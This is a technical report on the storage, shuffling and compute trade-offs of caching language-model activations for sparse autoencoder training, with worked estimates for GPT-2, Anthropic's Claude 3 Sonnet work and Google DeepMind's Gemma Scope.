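# Storing or regenerating model activations for sparse autoencoder training

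## Why the training data of a sparse autoencoder is so large

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger network represents. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends each token through a stack of layers. At any chosen point in the stack, the model represents the token as a vector of numbers called an activation. The length of this vector is the activation width, which is 768 for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can read activations at several positions inside a layer, such as the output of its attention block, or from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. A site is a choice of model, layer and position, and an SAE normally learns from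 a single site.

A single entry of an activation is rarely meaningful on its own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that a model represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread over many neurons as a direction in activation space. An SAE tries to recover these directions by learning a large dictionary of directions and expressing each activation as a sum of a few of them.

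It does so in two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of weights, and the decoder turns the weights back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is several times the activation width, and sometimes hundreds of times. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all latents to zero for any given token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of $\sigma$ that keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias vectors $b$ to shrink the reconstruction loss, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and some versions add a penalty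 for using too many latents.

Training an SAE requires only a supply of activation vectors, because the loss doesn't include text or the language model's predictions. The equations are the same whether the vectors are read from disk or come directly from the model, but the engineering is very different.

### From tokens to terabytes

The size of a stored set of activations follows from one product:

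$$\text{storage} = \text{tokens} \times \text{activation width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

For GPT-2 small, with 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each, one token takes 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes. The token itself takes two, because a two-byte integer can label every entry in a vocabulary of 50,257. So the activations at one site fill 1,536 times the space of the text that produced them. For Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, put the factor at 4,096, counting 2 bytes of text against 8 kilobytes of activation. (Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries strictly needs slightly more than two bytes. The picture stays the same.)

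The other large factor is the number of tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer with only 512 neurons, and report that more data made the learned features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. The number grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so doubling the latents requires about 50% more tokens. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and they lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

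By the formula, the activations of GPT-2 small at one site take up 24.6 terabytes for 8 billion tokens, compared with 16 gigabytes for the tokenized text. Storing activations from three sites in each of the model's twelve layers would take 885 terabytes, even though the model itself is small enough to fit on a phone. Lieberum and colleagues, who worked with much larger models, stored about 20 pebibytes.

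The number of bytes per number is the only factor that a project can cut without giving up tokens or changing the model. The 32-bit floating-point format, fp32, carries about seven significant decimal digits. Both fp16 and bf16 take half the space. The fp16 format keeps about three digits and covers a narrower range of magnitudes, while bf16 keeps the whole range of fp32 but only two to three digits. The integer formats int8 and int4 round each number to one of 256 or 16 evenly spaced levels, respectively, and in their simplest form they store one scale per token to set the spacing. The sizes per token in the table come from *How Small Can We Go?*, for which Yeung (2026) stored GPT-2 small activations in all these formats. The values in the last column are calculated.

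| Format | Bytes per token, GPT-2 small | 8 billion tokens, one site |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 3,072 | 24.6 TB |
| fp16 or bf16 | 1,536 | 12.3 TB |
| int8 | 772 | 6.2 TB |
| int4 | 388 | 3.1 TB |

The integer rows are four bytes larger than an exact quarter and eighth of fp32 because they also store the scale. Rounding can change which latents the SAE learns, a drawback the table doesn't show.

### Three ways to supply the vectors

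A team can run the language model over all of its text once, write every activation to a cache on disk or in cloud storage, and train the SAE afterwards. The language model and the SAE then never need to be on the same hardware at the same time, and any later SAE for the same site can be trained on the same files.

On-the-fly generation runs the language model during SAE training and discards the activations after use. This needs almost no disk space, but training another SAE later requires repeating every forward pass. He et al. used this method and identify the repeated computation as its main limitation.

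The third option is a cache with replay, in which the project saves fewer activations than the training run will consume and goes through them several times. This requires two separate counts, which *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) also distinguishes. The storage formula uses the number of unique activations in the cache. The work of training the SAE depends on the number of presentations, meaning the times an activation is used in training, including repeats.

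All three routes have to mix the order of activations, because activations from the same document are very similar and a batch of neighbouring tokens is less varied than its size suggests. The usual remedy is a buffer, a pool of activations in memory from which the training program draws its batches at random. A larger buffer mixes more documents but takes up more memory, about 3 gigabytes per million activations for GPT-2 small in fp32.

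### How fast the data must arrive

A cache that fits on the disks may still be useless if the disks are slow. The SAE consumes activations at some number of tokens per second, and storage has to keep up:

$$\text{read rate} = \text{tokens per second} \times \text{activation width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Yeung's training run on GPT-2 small processed 10,017 tokens per second. At 3,072 bytes per token in fp32, that is 30.8 megabytes per second, which an ordinary hard drive can sustain. The machine used for the run, which had an Apple M5 chip, read the cache from memory-backed files at about 3 gigabytes per second, so loading was not an obstacle.

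Reading activations from disk becomes a bottleneck on faster hardware. An SAE has only two layers of weights, so each training step is short, and each step needs a new batch of long vectors, whereas a language model would need a batch of integers. Lieberum and colleagues found that one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, needs more than 1 gibibyte per second of disk reads to avoid waiting for data. Training several SAEs at once multiplies that figure if each reads the cache separately.

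### Producing an activation against training on it

Whether this much storage is worthwhile depends on how much computation it saves. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in a forward pass, because every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weights model for code, attributes this to the need to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

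Producing an activation requires only a forward pass, and that pass can stop at the site. For a site halfway up an 8-billion-parameter model, about 4 billion parameters do any work, which gives 8 billion FLOP per token. The SAE needs the full 6 FLOP per weight. Its encoder and decoder each hold (activation width × latents) weights, so training costs

$$12 \times \text{activation width} \times \text{latents}$$

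The FLOP per token figure includes every latent, active or not. The table below gives this report's estimates from these two rules, not measurements. The GPT-2 row uses an SAE of the size that Yeung trained, and the other rows assume an activation width of 4,096.

| Model, read at mid-depth | Latents | Producing one activation (billion FLOP) | Training on it (billion FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
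| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 0.085 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 8 billion parameters | 32,768 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 131,072 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 1,048,576 | 8 | 52 | 0.16 |

So the language model requires five times as much computation as an SAE with 32,768 latents, but only about a sixth as much as one with a million latents. The two require equal computation at around 163,000 latents.

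Counting every latent overstates the compute that a well-engineered SAE needs. Most latents are zero for any one token, and Gao and colleagues wrote routines that skip the zeros in everything except the encoder's forward pass. With extreme sparsity, the saving approaches a factor of six, which would raise all the ratios in the table sixfold, to about 30 for the 32,768-latent SAE and about 1 for the million-latent one. Real programs fall between the two counts. The other simplifications matter less. Attention adds work that grows with the length of the text, but at 1,024 tokens of context it comes to about 2% of the forward pass here, and the rounded figure of 8 billion parameters includes embedding parameters that Kaplan and colleagues would leave out. The ratio of running times may also differ from the ratio of FLOP, since the two programs may use the same chip with different efficiency.

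The dense count explains the spread in read rates too. Hardware that sustains $F$ FLOP per second on SAE training gets through $F / (12 \times \text{width} \times \text{latents})$ tokens per second. Multiply by the bytes per token and the activation width cancels:

$$\text{read rate} \approx \frac{F \times \text{bytes per number}}{12 \times \text{latents}}$$

At a sustained 100 trillion FLOP per second, training an SAE with 32,768 latents requires about 1 gigabyte of fp32 activations per second, while training one with a million latents requires about 32 megabytes per second. Narrower SAEs are therefore more likely to have to wait for data, and regenerating that data takes more compute relative to training them. These rates are estimates, and sparse routines would raise them.

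### When a cache pays

The ratio of generation to training puts a ceiling on what any cache can save. Koriagin and colleagues write the total compute of training on fresh activations, divided by that of training with replay, as

$$\frac{N\,(C_{gen} + C_{SAE})}{U\,C_{gen} + N\,C_{SAE}}$$

where $N$ is the number of presentations, $U$ the number of unique activations, and the two $C$s are the costs per token of generation and of SAE training. Take the 32,768-latent SAE with its ratio of 5, and show each activation sixteen times. The total falls by a factor of about 4.6, and no amount of further replay can take it past 6, because the SAE's own training remains. For the million-latent SAE the same sixteen passes save a factor of 1.14. Koriagin and colleagues call the ratio idealized and did not measure running times. It also leaves out the price of the disks.

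Adding that price gives the general condition. Suppose a project trains $K$ SAEs at one site, one after another, each for $N$ presentations. With on-the-fly generation the language model must process $K \times N$ tokens. With a cache it processes $U$, once. The cache pays when

$$(K N - U) \times \text{price of one activation} \;>\; \text{price of storing } U \text{ activations} + \text{price of reading } K N$$

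with everything in the same currency, and with the storage bill growing for as long as the files stay on disk. In words, the forward passes that the cache saves, over all the SAEs trained on it, have to cost more than keeping and reading the cache.

If a project trains one SAE and never repeats an activation, then $K$ is 1, $U$ equals $N$, and the left side is zero, so a cache saves no forward passes. Other benefits, such as a better shuffle or the chance to restart a failed run, may still justify building one. A cache does save forward passes from the second SAE on, and SAE projects seldom stop at one, because researchers want several widths and levels of sparsity for the same site. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that work on all layers of a model together). It offers both modes and recommends the cache because the single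 pass of preprocessing is soon offset once training reuses the activations.

Only SAEs that a project decides to train after seeing its first results should count towards $K$, because only they add to the saving from storing activations. If a project knows all its settings in advance, it can feed one stream of fresh activations to every SAE at once, generating each activation once and storing none. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge this, although they built a cache.

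The size of the language model also affects how much computation a cache saves per byte. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the parameter count of a standard transformer grows with the number of layers times the square of the activation width, whereas the bytes in an activation grow only with the width. By this report's own calculation, each byte of fp32 activations cached at mid-depth takes about 28,000 FLOP of forward pass to regenerate in GPT-2 small and about 490,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model. At equal disk and chip prices, a cache for the larger model therefore saves about 18 times as much computation per byte each time a later SAE reuses it. This advantage shrinks when one forward pass supplies activations for many sites, because the sites share the computation but each still needs its own disk space.

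## Anthropic: shuffling 100 terabytes of activations

A language model produces activations in the order it reads the corpus, so a thousand neighbouring vectors in a fresh cache may all come from one article. SAE training normally needs them in random order. Shuffling a small dataset takes one line of code, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that it took days once the data approached 100 terabytes. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes the method that became too slow and its replacement.

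### Why the order matters

Activations from the same document are alike because each one reflects the preceding text as well as its own token. Anthropic shuffles them to keep SAEs from learning "spurious, order-dependent patterns", though it gives no examples. Most neural networks have this problem, because training on the same examples in a different order produces different weights. *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a post by the trading firm Jane Street whose method Anthropic later extended, describes a classifier that sees 50,000 cats and then 50,000 dogs. The classifier first learns that everything is a cat, then that everything is a dog, and loses most of the finer distinctions in the process.

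Order also matters within a single batch. Training averages over the batch so that the quirks of individual examples cancel out, but they cancel less when many examples come from the same text.

A short calculation shows how well a given shuffle separates the tokens of one text. Suppose that a program pools $B$ activations from whole contexts of $L$ tokens each (a context is the stretch of text that the model processes at once) and draws batches of $b$ from the pool at random. Each activation has a chance of $b/B$ of landing in a given batch, so the number that one context contributes is on average

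$$\frac{L \times b}{B}$$

With contexts of 1,024 tokens and batches of 4,096 activations, shuffling a pool of one million activations, the bucket size used for Gemma Scope, puts about 4 activations from each context into a batch. Without shuffling, a batch contains all 1,024 activations from each of four contexts. With a pool of 100 billion, nearly every activation in a batch comes from a different context. The formula is only approximate for a continually refilled buffer, such as the one used for Llama Scope.

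### From one GPU to 100 terabytes

Anthropic's first training sets fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), where shuffling was trivial. For the much larger dataset from the one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million contexts through the model, kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion together. Keeping only some tokens lowers $L$ in the formula, but it means computing activations that the SAE is never trained on. Training then took a million steps with batches of 8,192, using just over 8 billion activations without repeating any.

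Some latents die during training, meaning that they stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues limited the tokens per context because they list using too many as one likely cause, along with repeated passes over the same data. With 10 billion activations in one shuffle, an average batch contains less than one pair of activations from the same context.

The size of this dataset is uncertain. Anthropic later wrote that by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity* it had 100 terabytes of training data, or 100 billion activations of 1 kilobyte each. The size per activation is consistent with the paper, since an activation of 512 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 1,024 bytes. But the paper's 10 billion activations would fill only about 10 terabytes. Anthropic may have been counting several datasets together, but neither publication explains the difference.

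### When every job reads everything

Once the data outgrew memory, the team divided the shuffled output among $K$ jobs and used a permutation to assign every activation its final position. Each job streamed through the whole dataset and wrote out the activations that belonged in its $1/K$ of the output. The team chose this method because it was quick to implement, although they knew a distributed shuffle could scale further.

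Together the jobs read the dataset $K$ times, so with 100 jobs, shuffling 100 terabytes means reading 10 petabytes. If each job has to hold its share in memory, $K$ must grow with the dataset, and the total reading grows with the square of the data, so ten times as many activations mean a hundred times as many bytes read. Adding machines doesn't remove the wait, because every job still has to read every byte. At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, one job needs 28 hours to read 100 terabytes. This fits Anthropic's account that shuffling first took hours and later took days.

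### Scattering first, then shuffling in memory

Jane Street's algorithm goes through the data twice, however many files it uses. The first pass reads the records in order and appends each one to one of $K$ files, chosen at random. The second pass loads one file at a time into memory, shuffles it, and appends it to the output. Here is a run with three files and twelve activations, four each from texts A, B and C:

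| File | After the first pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2, B1, B4, C2 | B4, C2, A2, B1 |
| 2 | A1, A3, B3, C1, C3 | C3, A1, B3, C1, A3 |
| 3 | A4, B2, C4 | B2, C4, A4 |

The last column, read from top to bottom, gives the final order. Every possible order is equally likely because the method is equivalent to giving each record a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by that number, which is known to produce an unbiased shuffle. Choosing a file amounts to sorting by the leading digits, and shuffling within the file amounts to sorting by the remaining digits.

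The files come out uneven, as in the table, but when they are large, the differences are tiny relative to their size. If a file is expected to hold $s$ records, the standard deviation of its size is slightly under $\sqrt{s}$. For 100 terabytes of one-kilobyte activations split into 100 files, $s$ is a billion, and six standard deviations are about 190,000 records, or 0.02% of the file.

Anthropic extended this to many machines and passes. In each pass, $N$ jobs each read $1/N$ of the dataset, shuffle it, and write it out as $K$ files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the activations for the first $1/K$ of the final output, though not yet in their final order. The second files hold those for the second $1/K$, and so on. This turns one large shuffle into $K$ shuffles, each $K$ times smaller. If these fit in memory, one more pass finishes the work. If they don't, the team splits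 them again.

In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory and writes 100 files of 1 gigabyte each. One pass can shuffle up to 100 gigabytes of data, two passes 10 terabytes, three passes 1 petabyte, and four passes 100 petabytes. A 100-terabyte dataset therefore needs three passes. The first pass takes 1,000 jobs and produces 100 groups of files, with 1 terabyte in each group. The second splits each group into 100 smaller groups of 10 gigabytes, and the third shuffles each of those in memory. Two passes would be enough only on machines that can hold 1 terabyte in memory.

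| Method for 100 TB | Memory per job | Total data read |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 jobs reads everything | 1 TB | 10 PB |
| Two passes, $K$ = 100 | 1 TB | 200 TB |
| Each of 1,000 jobs reads everything | 100 GB | 100 PB |
| Three passes, $K$ = 100 | 100 GB | 300 TB |

The table assumes that jobs using the older method hold their share of the output in memory. The newer method also writes the whole dataset on every pass, while the older one writes it only once, but this barely reduces the saving. With a terabyte of memory per job, the newer method reads and writes a total of 400 terabytes over two passes, compared with 10.1 petabytes for the older method. Anthropic reports that shuffling has been quick and trouble-free since the change.

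The training program could avoid the copying by fetching activations from random places in a cache left in reading order, but small random reads are very slow. Jane Street timed them on 220 million examples of 9 kilobytes each, stored in compressed files. Fetching the examples one by one in random order took 0.39 seconds each, so the whole dataset would take 2.75 years. By the same measurements, the two-pass shuffle and a read of the result took about a day. Even with uncompressed data on local solid-state drives, reading in sequence was 48 times as fast as reading at random. Random access might be competitive for records of around 500 kilobytes, but activations are usually only a few kilobytes.

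Jane Street also recommends a shortcut that suits activation caches well. The program that produces the data can write each item to a randomly chosen file, and the training program can shuffle each file when it loads it. This fully shuffles the cache with one write and one read, which is no more than training from an unshuffled cache would take. Each file has to fit in the training machine's memory. At 100 gigabytes per file, 100 terabytes would require 1,000 files. Anthropic doesn't say whether it combines the steps this way.

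### The activations of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They credit team members with scaling up activation collection, creating a "scalable shuffle" that left the examples fully shuffled, and streaming the data into training faster. They trained each SAE in a single pass over its data. The text resembled part of the model's pretraining data and contained no conversations in the format Anthropic uses to finetune Claude.

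Anthropic chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer (the block of neurons inside each transformer layer), so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. By the storage formula, the cache is also proportionally smaller. Before the largest run, Anthropic trained SAEs with many combinations of width and training length to find the best way to allocate a given amount of compute. A cache saves forward passes when many SAEs are trained at one site, although the paper doesn't specify whether all of those runs read the same files.

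Templeton and colleagues withhold the size of the model for safety and competitive reasons, and they give no activation width, number of stored activations or total storage, so a reader can't fully estimate the project's cost. The training recipe they refer to, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), has a suggested default of 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096, which would be 410 to 820 million activations. But the recipe also includes adjusting the number of steps with scaling laws, as Templeton and colleagues did for their largest SAE, so the default is a poor guide to the Sonnet runs.

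Anthropic's pipeline also uses stored activations to show researchers what each latent responds to. It searches 100 million tokens, whose activations Anthropic keeps in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. For each latent, it records the tokens that activate it most strongly and a random sample of others that activate it, then calculates how the latent responds to the tokens around each one. This last step depends on which tokens were neighbours, and a shuffled cache loses that information unless every record also includes its original position.

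The examples for any one latent are spread across the whole dataset, so at first the jobs could not easily read only the activations they needed. The team added a pass that goes through the activations once and copies those needed for each group of latents into a separate file. This pass works like the scatter step of the shuffle, except that it chooses files by latent group instead of at random.

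### Does a full shuffle beat a partial one?

No published experiment appears to compare the two. The nearest is an informal one in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, which compares a partial shuffle with none. The SAEs were trained on a one-layer model, usually with batches of 4,096 drawn from a shuffled buffer of 524,288 activations. The contexts were 128 tokens long, so by the formula each contributed about one activation to a batch, compared with all 128 without the shuffle. The three SAEs trained without shuffling did slightly better than the shuffled ones on the trade-off between the number of active latents and how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The author had expected them to do much worse.

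The author found this surprising and did not recommend giving up shuffling. The runs were short, at 245 million tokens or fewer, and the documents already arrived in random order. A one-layer model may also carry less shared context from token to token than a large model. In the comments on *A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*, a researcher who had examined an SAE trained on GPT-4 argued that unshuffled training eventually reaches the same result if the learning rate and batch size are well tuned, but wastes computation. The researcher guessed from preliminary experiments and intuition that the waste is substantial.

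A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much a full shuffle could add. If the training signals from two activations in the same context have correlation $\rho$, and an average activation shares its batch with $c$ others from its own context, the batch is worth about $b/(1 + \rho c)$ independent activations. The correlations in this table are assumptions, and the contexts have 1,024 tokens:

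| Shuffle | Worth of a 4,096 batch, $\rho$ = 0.01 | Worth of a 4,096 batch, $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 40 |
| Pools of one million | 3,931 | 2,887 |
| Full, 100 billion | 4,096 | 4,096 |

In both columns the partial shuffle recovers most of the loss. The full shuffle would gain about another 4% if the correlation is weak and about another 40% if it is strong, so measuring $\rho$ on a large model would largely settle whether the full shuffle is worth doing.

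The estimate is for a single batch and doesn't account for similarity between successive batches. A pool of one million activations supplies 244 batches in a row, all from the same thousand or so contexts. If the corpus is sorted by source, with all the code before all the novels, those contexts will also resemble one another, and the SAE will train on one kind of text for hundreds of batches. Shuffling the documents before the forward pass prevents this and takes little work, because the text is more than a thousand times smaller than its activations.

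## Gemma Scope: petabytes of stored activations

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs released in July 2024, on cached activations. The cache for a single site in Gemma 2 9B took slightly more than the 100 terabytes that Anthropic had learned to shuffle. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the larger Gemma 2 27B. In each layer of the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs at three sites: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after both. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for more than 400 combinations of site and width, each at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000. They released the weights because the cost of training had kept most researchers outside industry from working with SAEs at this scale.

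Gemma 2 processes text like that used to pretrain Gemma 1, an earlier model. The pipeline discards the activations of special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a document or fill empty space. It shuffles the rest in groups and writes them to hard drives as raw 32-bit numbers, in shards of 10 to 20 gibibytes (GiB, about 7% more than a gigabyte). The training program rescales the activations by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. Without this step, their size can differ between sites by several orders of magnitude, so a setting that works at one site might fail at another.

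### Where 20 pebibytes come from

Lieberum and colleagues put the activations of 8 billion tokens at one Gemma 2 9B site at about 100 tebibytes (TiB, each about 1.1 terabytes). For all sites of the 2B and 9B models they give about 17 pebibytes (PiB, each 1,024 TiB). Both figures follow from the size of the models. The 9B model has 42 layers and therefore 126 sites, and the 2B model has 26 layers and 78 sites. With 100 TiB for each of the larger model's sites and 67 TiB for each of the smaller one's, the total is

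$$126 \times 100 + 78 \times 67 = 17{,}826 \text{ TiB} \approx 17.4 \text{ PiB}$$

A more exact count comes out slightly higher, because 100 TiB is rounded down and the attention outputs have a different width from the other two positions. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the language models, gives the dimensions used here:

| Sites, with 8 billion tokens each | Number of sites | Activation width | TiB per site | PiB in total |
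|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MLP output and residual stream | 84 | 3,584 | 104 | 8.6 |
| 9B, attention outputs | 42 | 4,096 | 119 | 4.9 |
| 2B, MLP output and residual stream | 52 | 2,304 | 67 | 3.4 |
| 2B, attention outputs | 26 | 2,048 | 60 | 1.5 |
| All | 204 | | | 18.4 |

The whole project stored about 20 PiB. Some of the difference comes from the SAEs with a million latents, which trained on 16 billion tokens instead of 8 billion at three sites in each model. The team also cached three sites of Gemma 2 27B and three of an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. By the same formula, these additions take up 1.2 PiB and bring the exact count to 19.6 PiB. The team kept a large reserve of tokens as well.

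Much of this volume comes from storing activations as 32-bit numbers and using each one only once. Storing 16-bit numbers would have halved the volume, if the SAEs could tolerate the rounding. Reusing activations would also have reduced it, and Koriagin and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 this way in their tests.

### Why the team stored them

Lieberum and colleagues give two reasons for storing activations. First, they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. The exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure, but they expect the relationship to hold in general. Second, the stored activations let them vary sparsity independently of the other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they wanted.

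The second reason follows from how these SAEs learn. Their training loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. A researcher who wants about 50 active latents per token can't enter 50 anywhere. They have to choose a value of $\lambda$, train an SAE, see how many latents it uses, and try again if the number is wrong. With a cache, none of these attempts needs another run of the language model.

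According to the paper, generating activations during training would be better if disk space is strictly limited, if the available disks can't deliver the data fast enough, or if the researchers know their exact combinations of settings in advance. In the last case, one stream of activations can supply every SAE.

### Testing the cost claim

Regenerating the activations of 8 billion tokens requires a forward pass through Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma 2* lists 8.32 billion parameters outside the embedding, so at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the pass takes 1.33 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Attention over contexts of 1,024 tokens adds about 2%, bringing the total to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish in about 97 hours.

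Lieberum and colleagues don't publish the prices behind their claim. The comparison below assumes $3 per hour for the accelerator, $20 per terabyte per month for cloud storage, and $20 per terabyte to buy hard drives that last five years. These are round assumptions rather than quoted prices. At these rates, one regeneration costs about $290. The activations of one residual-stream site take up 115 terabytes:

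| Storage for 115 TB | 10 days | 100 days | Time until storage costs as much as one regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud storage | $765 | $7,650 | 4 days |
| Bare hard drives | $13 | $126 | 230 days |

For the claim to hold, storing the data for 10 or 100 days must cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once. Cloud storage is far above this limit, since even 10 days of it cost more than twice as much as regeneration. Bare drives are well within the limit for 10 days, but 100 days on them cost a little less than half as much as regeneration. The price of the drives also leaves out servers, electricity, spare copies and staff. If these tripled the cost, 10 days of storage would still cost only about an eighth as much as regeneration.

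The claim is more plausible for older accelerators. The team trained most of its SAEs on Google's TPU v3, which has a peak of 123 trillion FLOP per second according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*. In one example of SAE training, the team achieved 51% of peak. If the language model ran at the same percentage on one of these chips, the forward pass would take about 620 hours. At $2 per hour, it would cost about $1,240, ten times the price of storing the activations on bare drives for 100 days. The claim is therefore plausible for a company that owns its disks and runs older chips, although the paper doesn't say which chips generated the activations.

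When each regeneration supplies activations for only one site, the price of storage determines whether storing them is cheaper than regenerating them. The assumed cloud price is about 60 times the cost of bare drives, a much larger gap than that between the two accelerators. A university group that rents both its chips and its storage should not expect the saving that Google DeepMind describes.

The comparison also changes if one forward pass supplies activations for several sites. A pass through all 42 layers computes the activations of all 126 sites, so regeneration costs $2.30 per site if a project can use them all. Storing one site's activations on bare drives costs more than that after two days. Sharing a pass among just three sites is enough to bring the cost of regeneration below ten times that of storing the data on bare drives for ten days.

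Sharing a forward pass this widely is difficult because all the SAEs have to be trained at the same time. The team trained most of its SAEs on eight TPU v3 chips each. At that rate, training one SAE at each of the 126 sites would occupy about 1,000 chips, and training five levels of sparsity at once would take about 5,000. All the jobs would have to keep pace with the same stream, or the project would need to store activations for the slow ones. A researcher who later wanted to retrain a single SAE would have to run a forward pass for that SAE alone.

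The same comparison for the whole project shows how much depends on this coordination. Lieberum and colleagues used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for its larger teacher model. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares this figure with the compute needed for two ways of producing the activations for the 204 sites of the 2B and 9B models. It assumes that every site has five sparsity levels for each of the two main widths, and that a separate pass stops halfway through the model on average.

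| Computation | FLOP | Share of the project's compute |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through each model, shared by all its sites | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| A separate pass for each of 2,040 SAEs | 7 × 10²² | about 120% |

Running the language model separately for every SAE would have more than doubled the compute and cost about $150,000 at the prices assumed above. Storing 20 PiB for 100 days would cost about $25,000 on bare drives and $1.5 million in the cloud. So the cache was worth its cost if the team had cheap disks and could not run its SAEs in step. If all the SAEs had run in step, the project would have needed almost no extra compute to generate the activations, but the team could not have chosen settings after seeing results.

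### Reading more than a gibibyte per second

Lieberum and colleagues give a read rate of more than 1 GiB per second for training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, which can be checked using an example in their paper. On eight TPU v3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents processes a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 activations per second.

The paper does not name the language model in this example. If it was Gemma 2 9B, each residual-stream activation takes up 14,336 bytes and the SAE needs 1.2 GiB per second, which is consistent with the reported requirement. If it was Gemma 2 2B, the SAE would need only 0.8 GiB per second.

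The reported efficiency points to the larger model. Lieberum and colleagues put the example's utilization at 50.8%, meaning that the useful arithmetic amounted to 50.8% of what the chips could do at their peak. For eight chips with the peak speed listed by Google Cloud, this is 5.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. One batch requires 12 × activation width × latents × 4,096 FLOP, so the width that fits a step of 45 milliseconds is

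$$\frac{5.0 \times 10^{14} \times 0.045}{12 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096} \approx 3{,}490$$

This is within 3% of the 9B model's residual stream width of 3,584 and far from the 2B model's 2,304. The match makes Gemma 2 9B much more likely than Gemma 2 2B, though it isn't proof, because the team may have counted operations slightly differently.

At this speed, the SAE processes 8 billion activations in about a day. If a hard drive holds 20 terabytes and reads 200 megabytes per second, six drives can store one site's activations, but it takes seven to read them fast enough to train one SAE. Training five SAEs at once with different sparsity penalties would take about 33 drives if each training run read the same files separately.

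Narrower SAEs process data faster. On the same chips at the same efficiency, an SAE with 16,384 latents would process more than 9 GiB of activations per second. Real runs might be slower, because the activations also have to move from the host computer's memory to the accelerators. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs this transfer takes longer than the training update.

Gemma Scope divided the work differently depending on the width of the SAE. In data parallelism, each chip holds the whole SAE and processes part of the batch. The host only has to send each activation to one chip, but after every step the chips must combine their gradients, which are as large as the SAE. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of the SAE and works on the whole batch. This needs very little communication between chips, but every chip must receive all the activations.

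The team used as much data parallelism as possible for its narrowest SAEs and as much tensor parallelism as possible for the others, because wider SAEs have larger gradients. For Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 0.5 gigabytes of gradients in 32-bit precision, while one with 131,072 latents has 3.8 gigabytes. A batch of activations takes up only 0.06 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting the batch just enough that the transfer from the host finishes slightly before the update does.

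### One reader for many SAEs

Since several SAEs train on the same site, the team had them share disk reads. A server reads activations from the cache and holds a fixed number of batches in a buffer, and training jobs request batches from it as they need them. Each site has several servers that read in parallel, each from a different contiguous slice of the site's data so that they don't read the same files.

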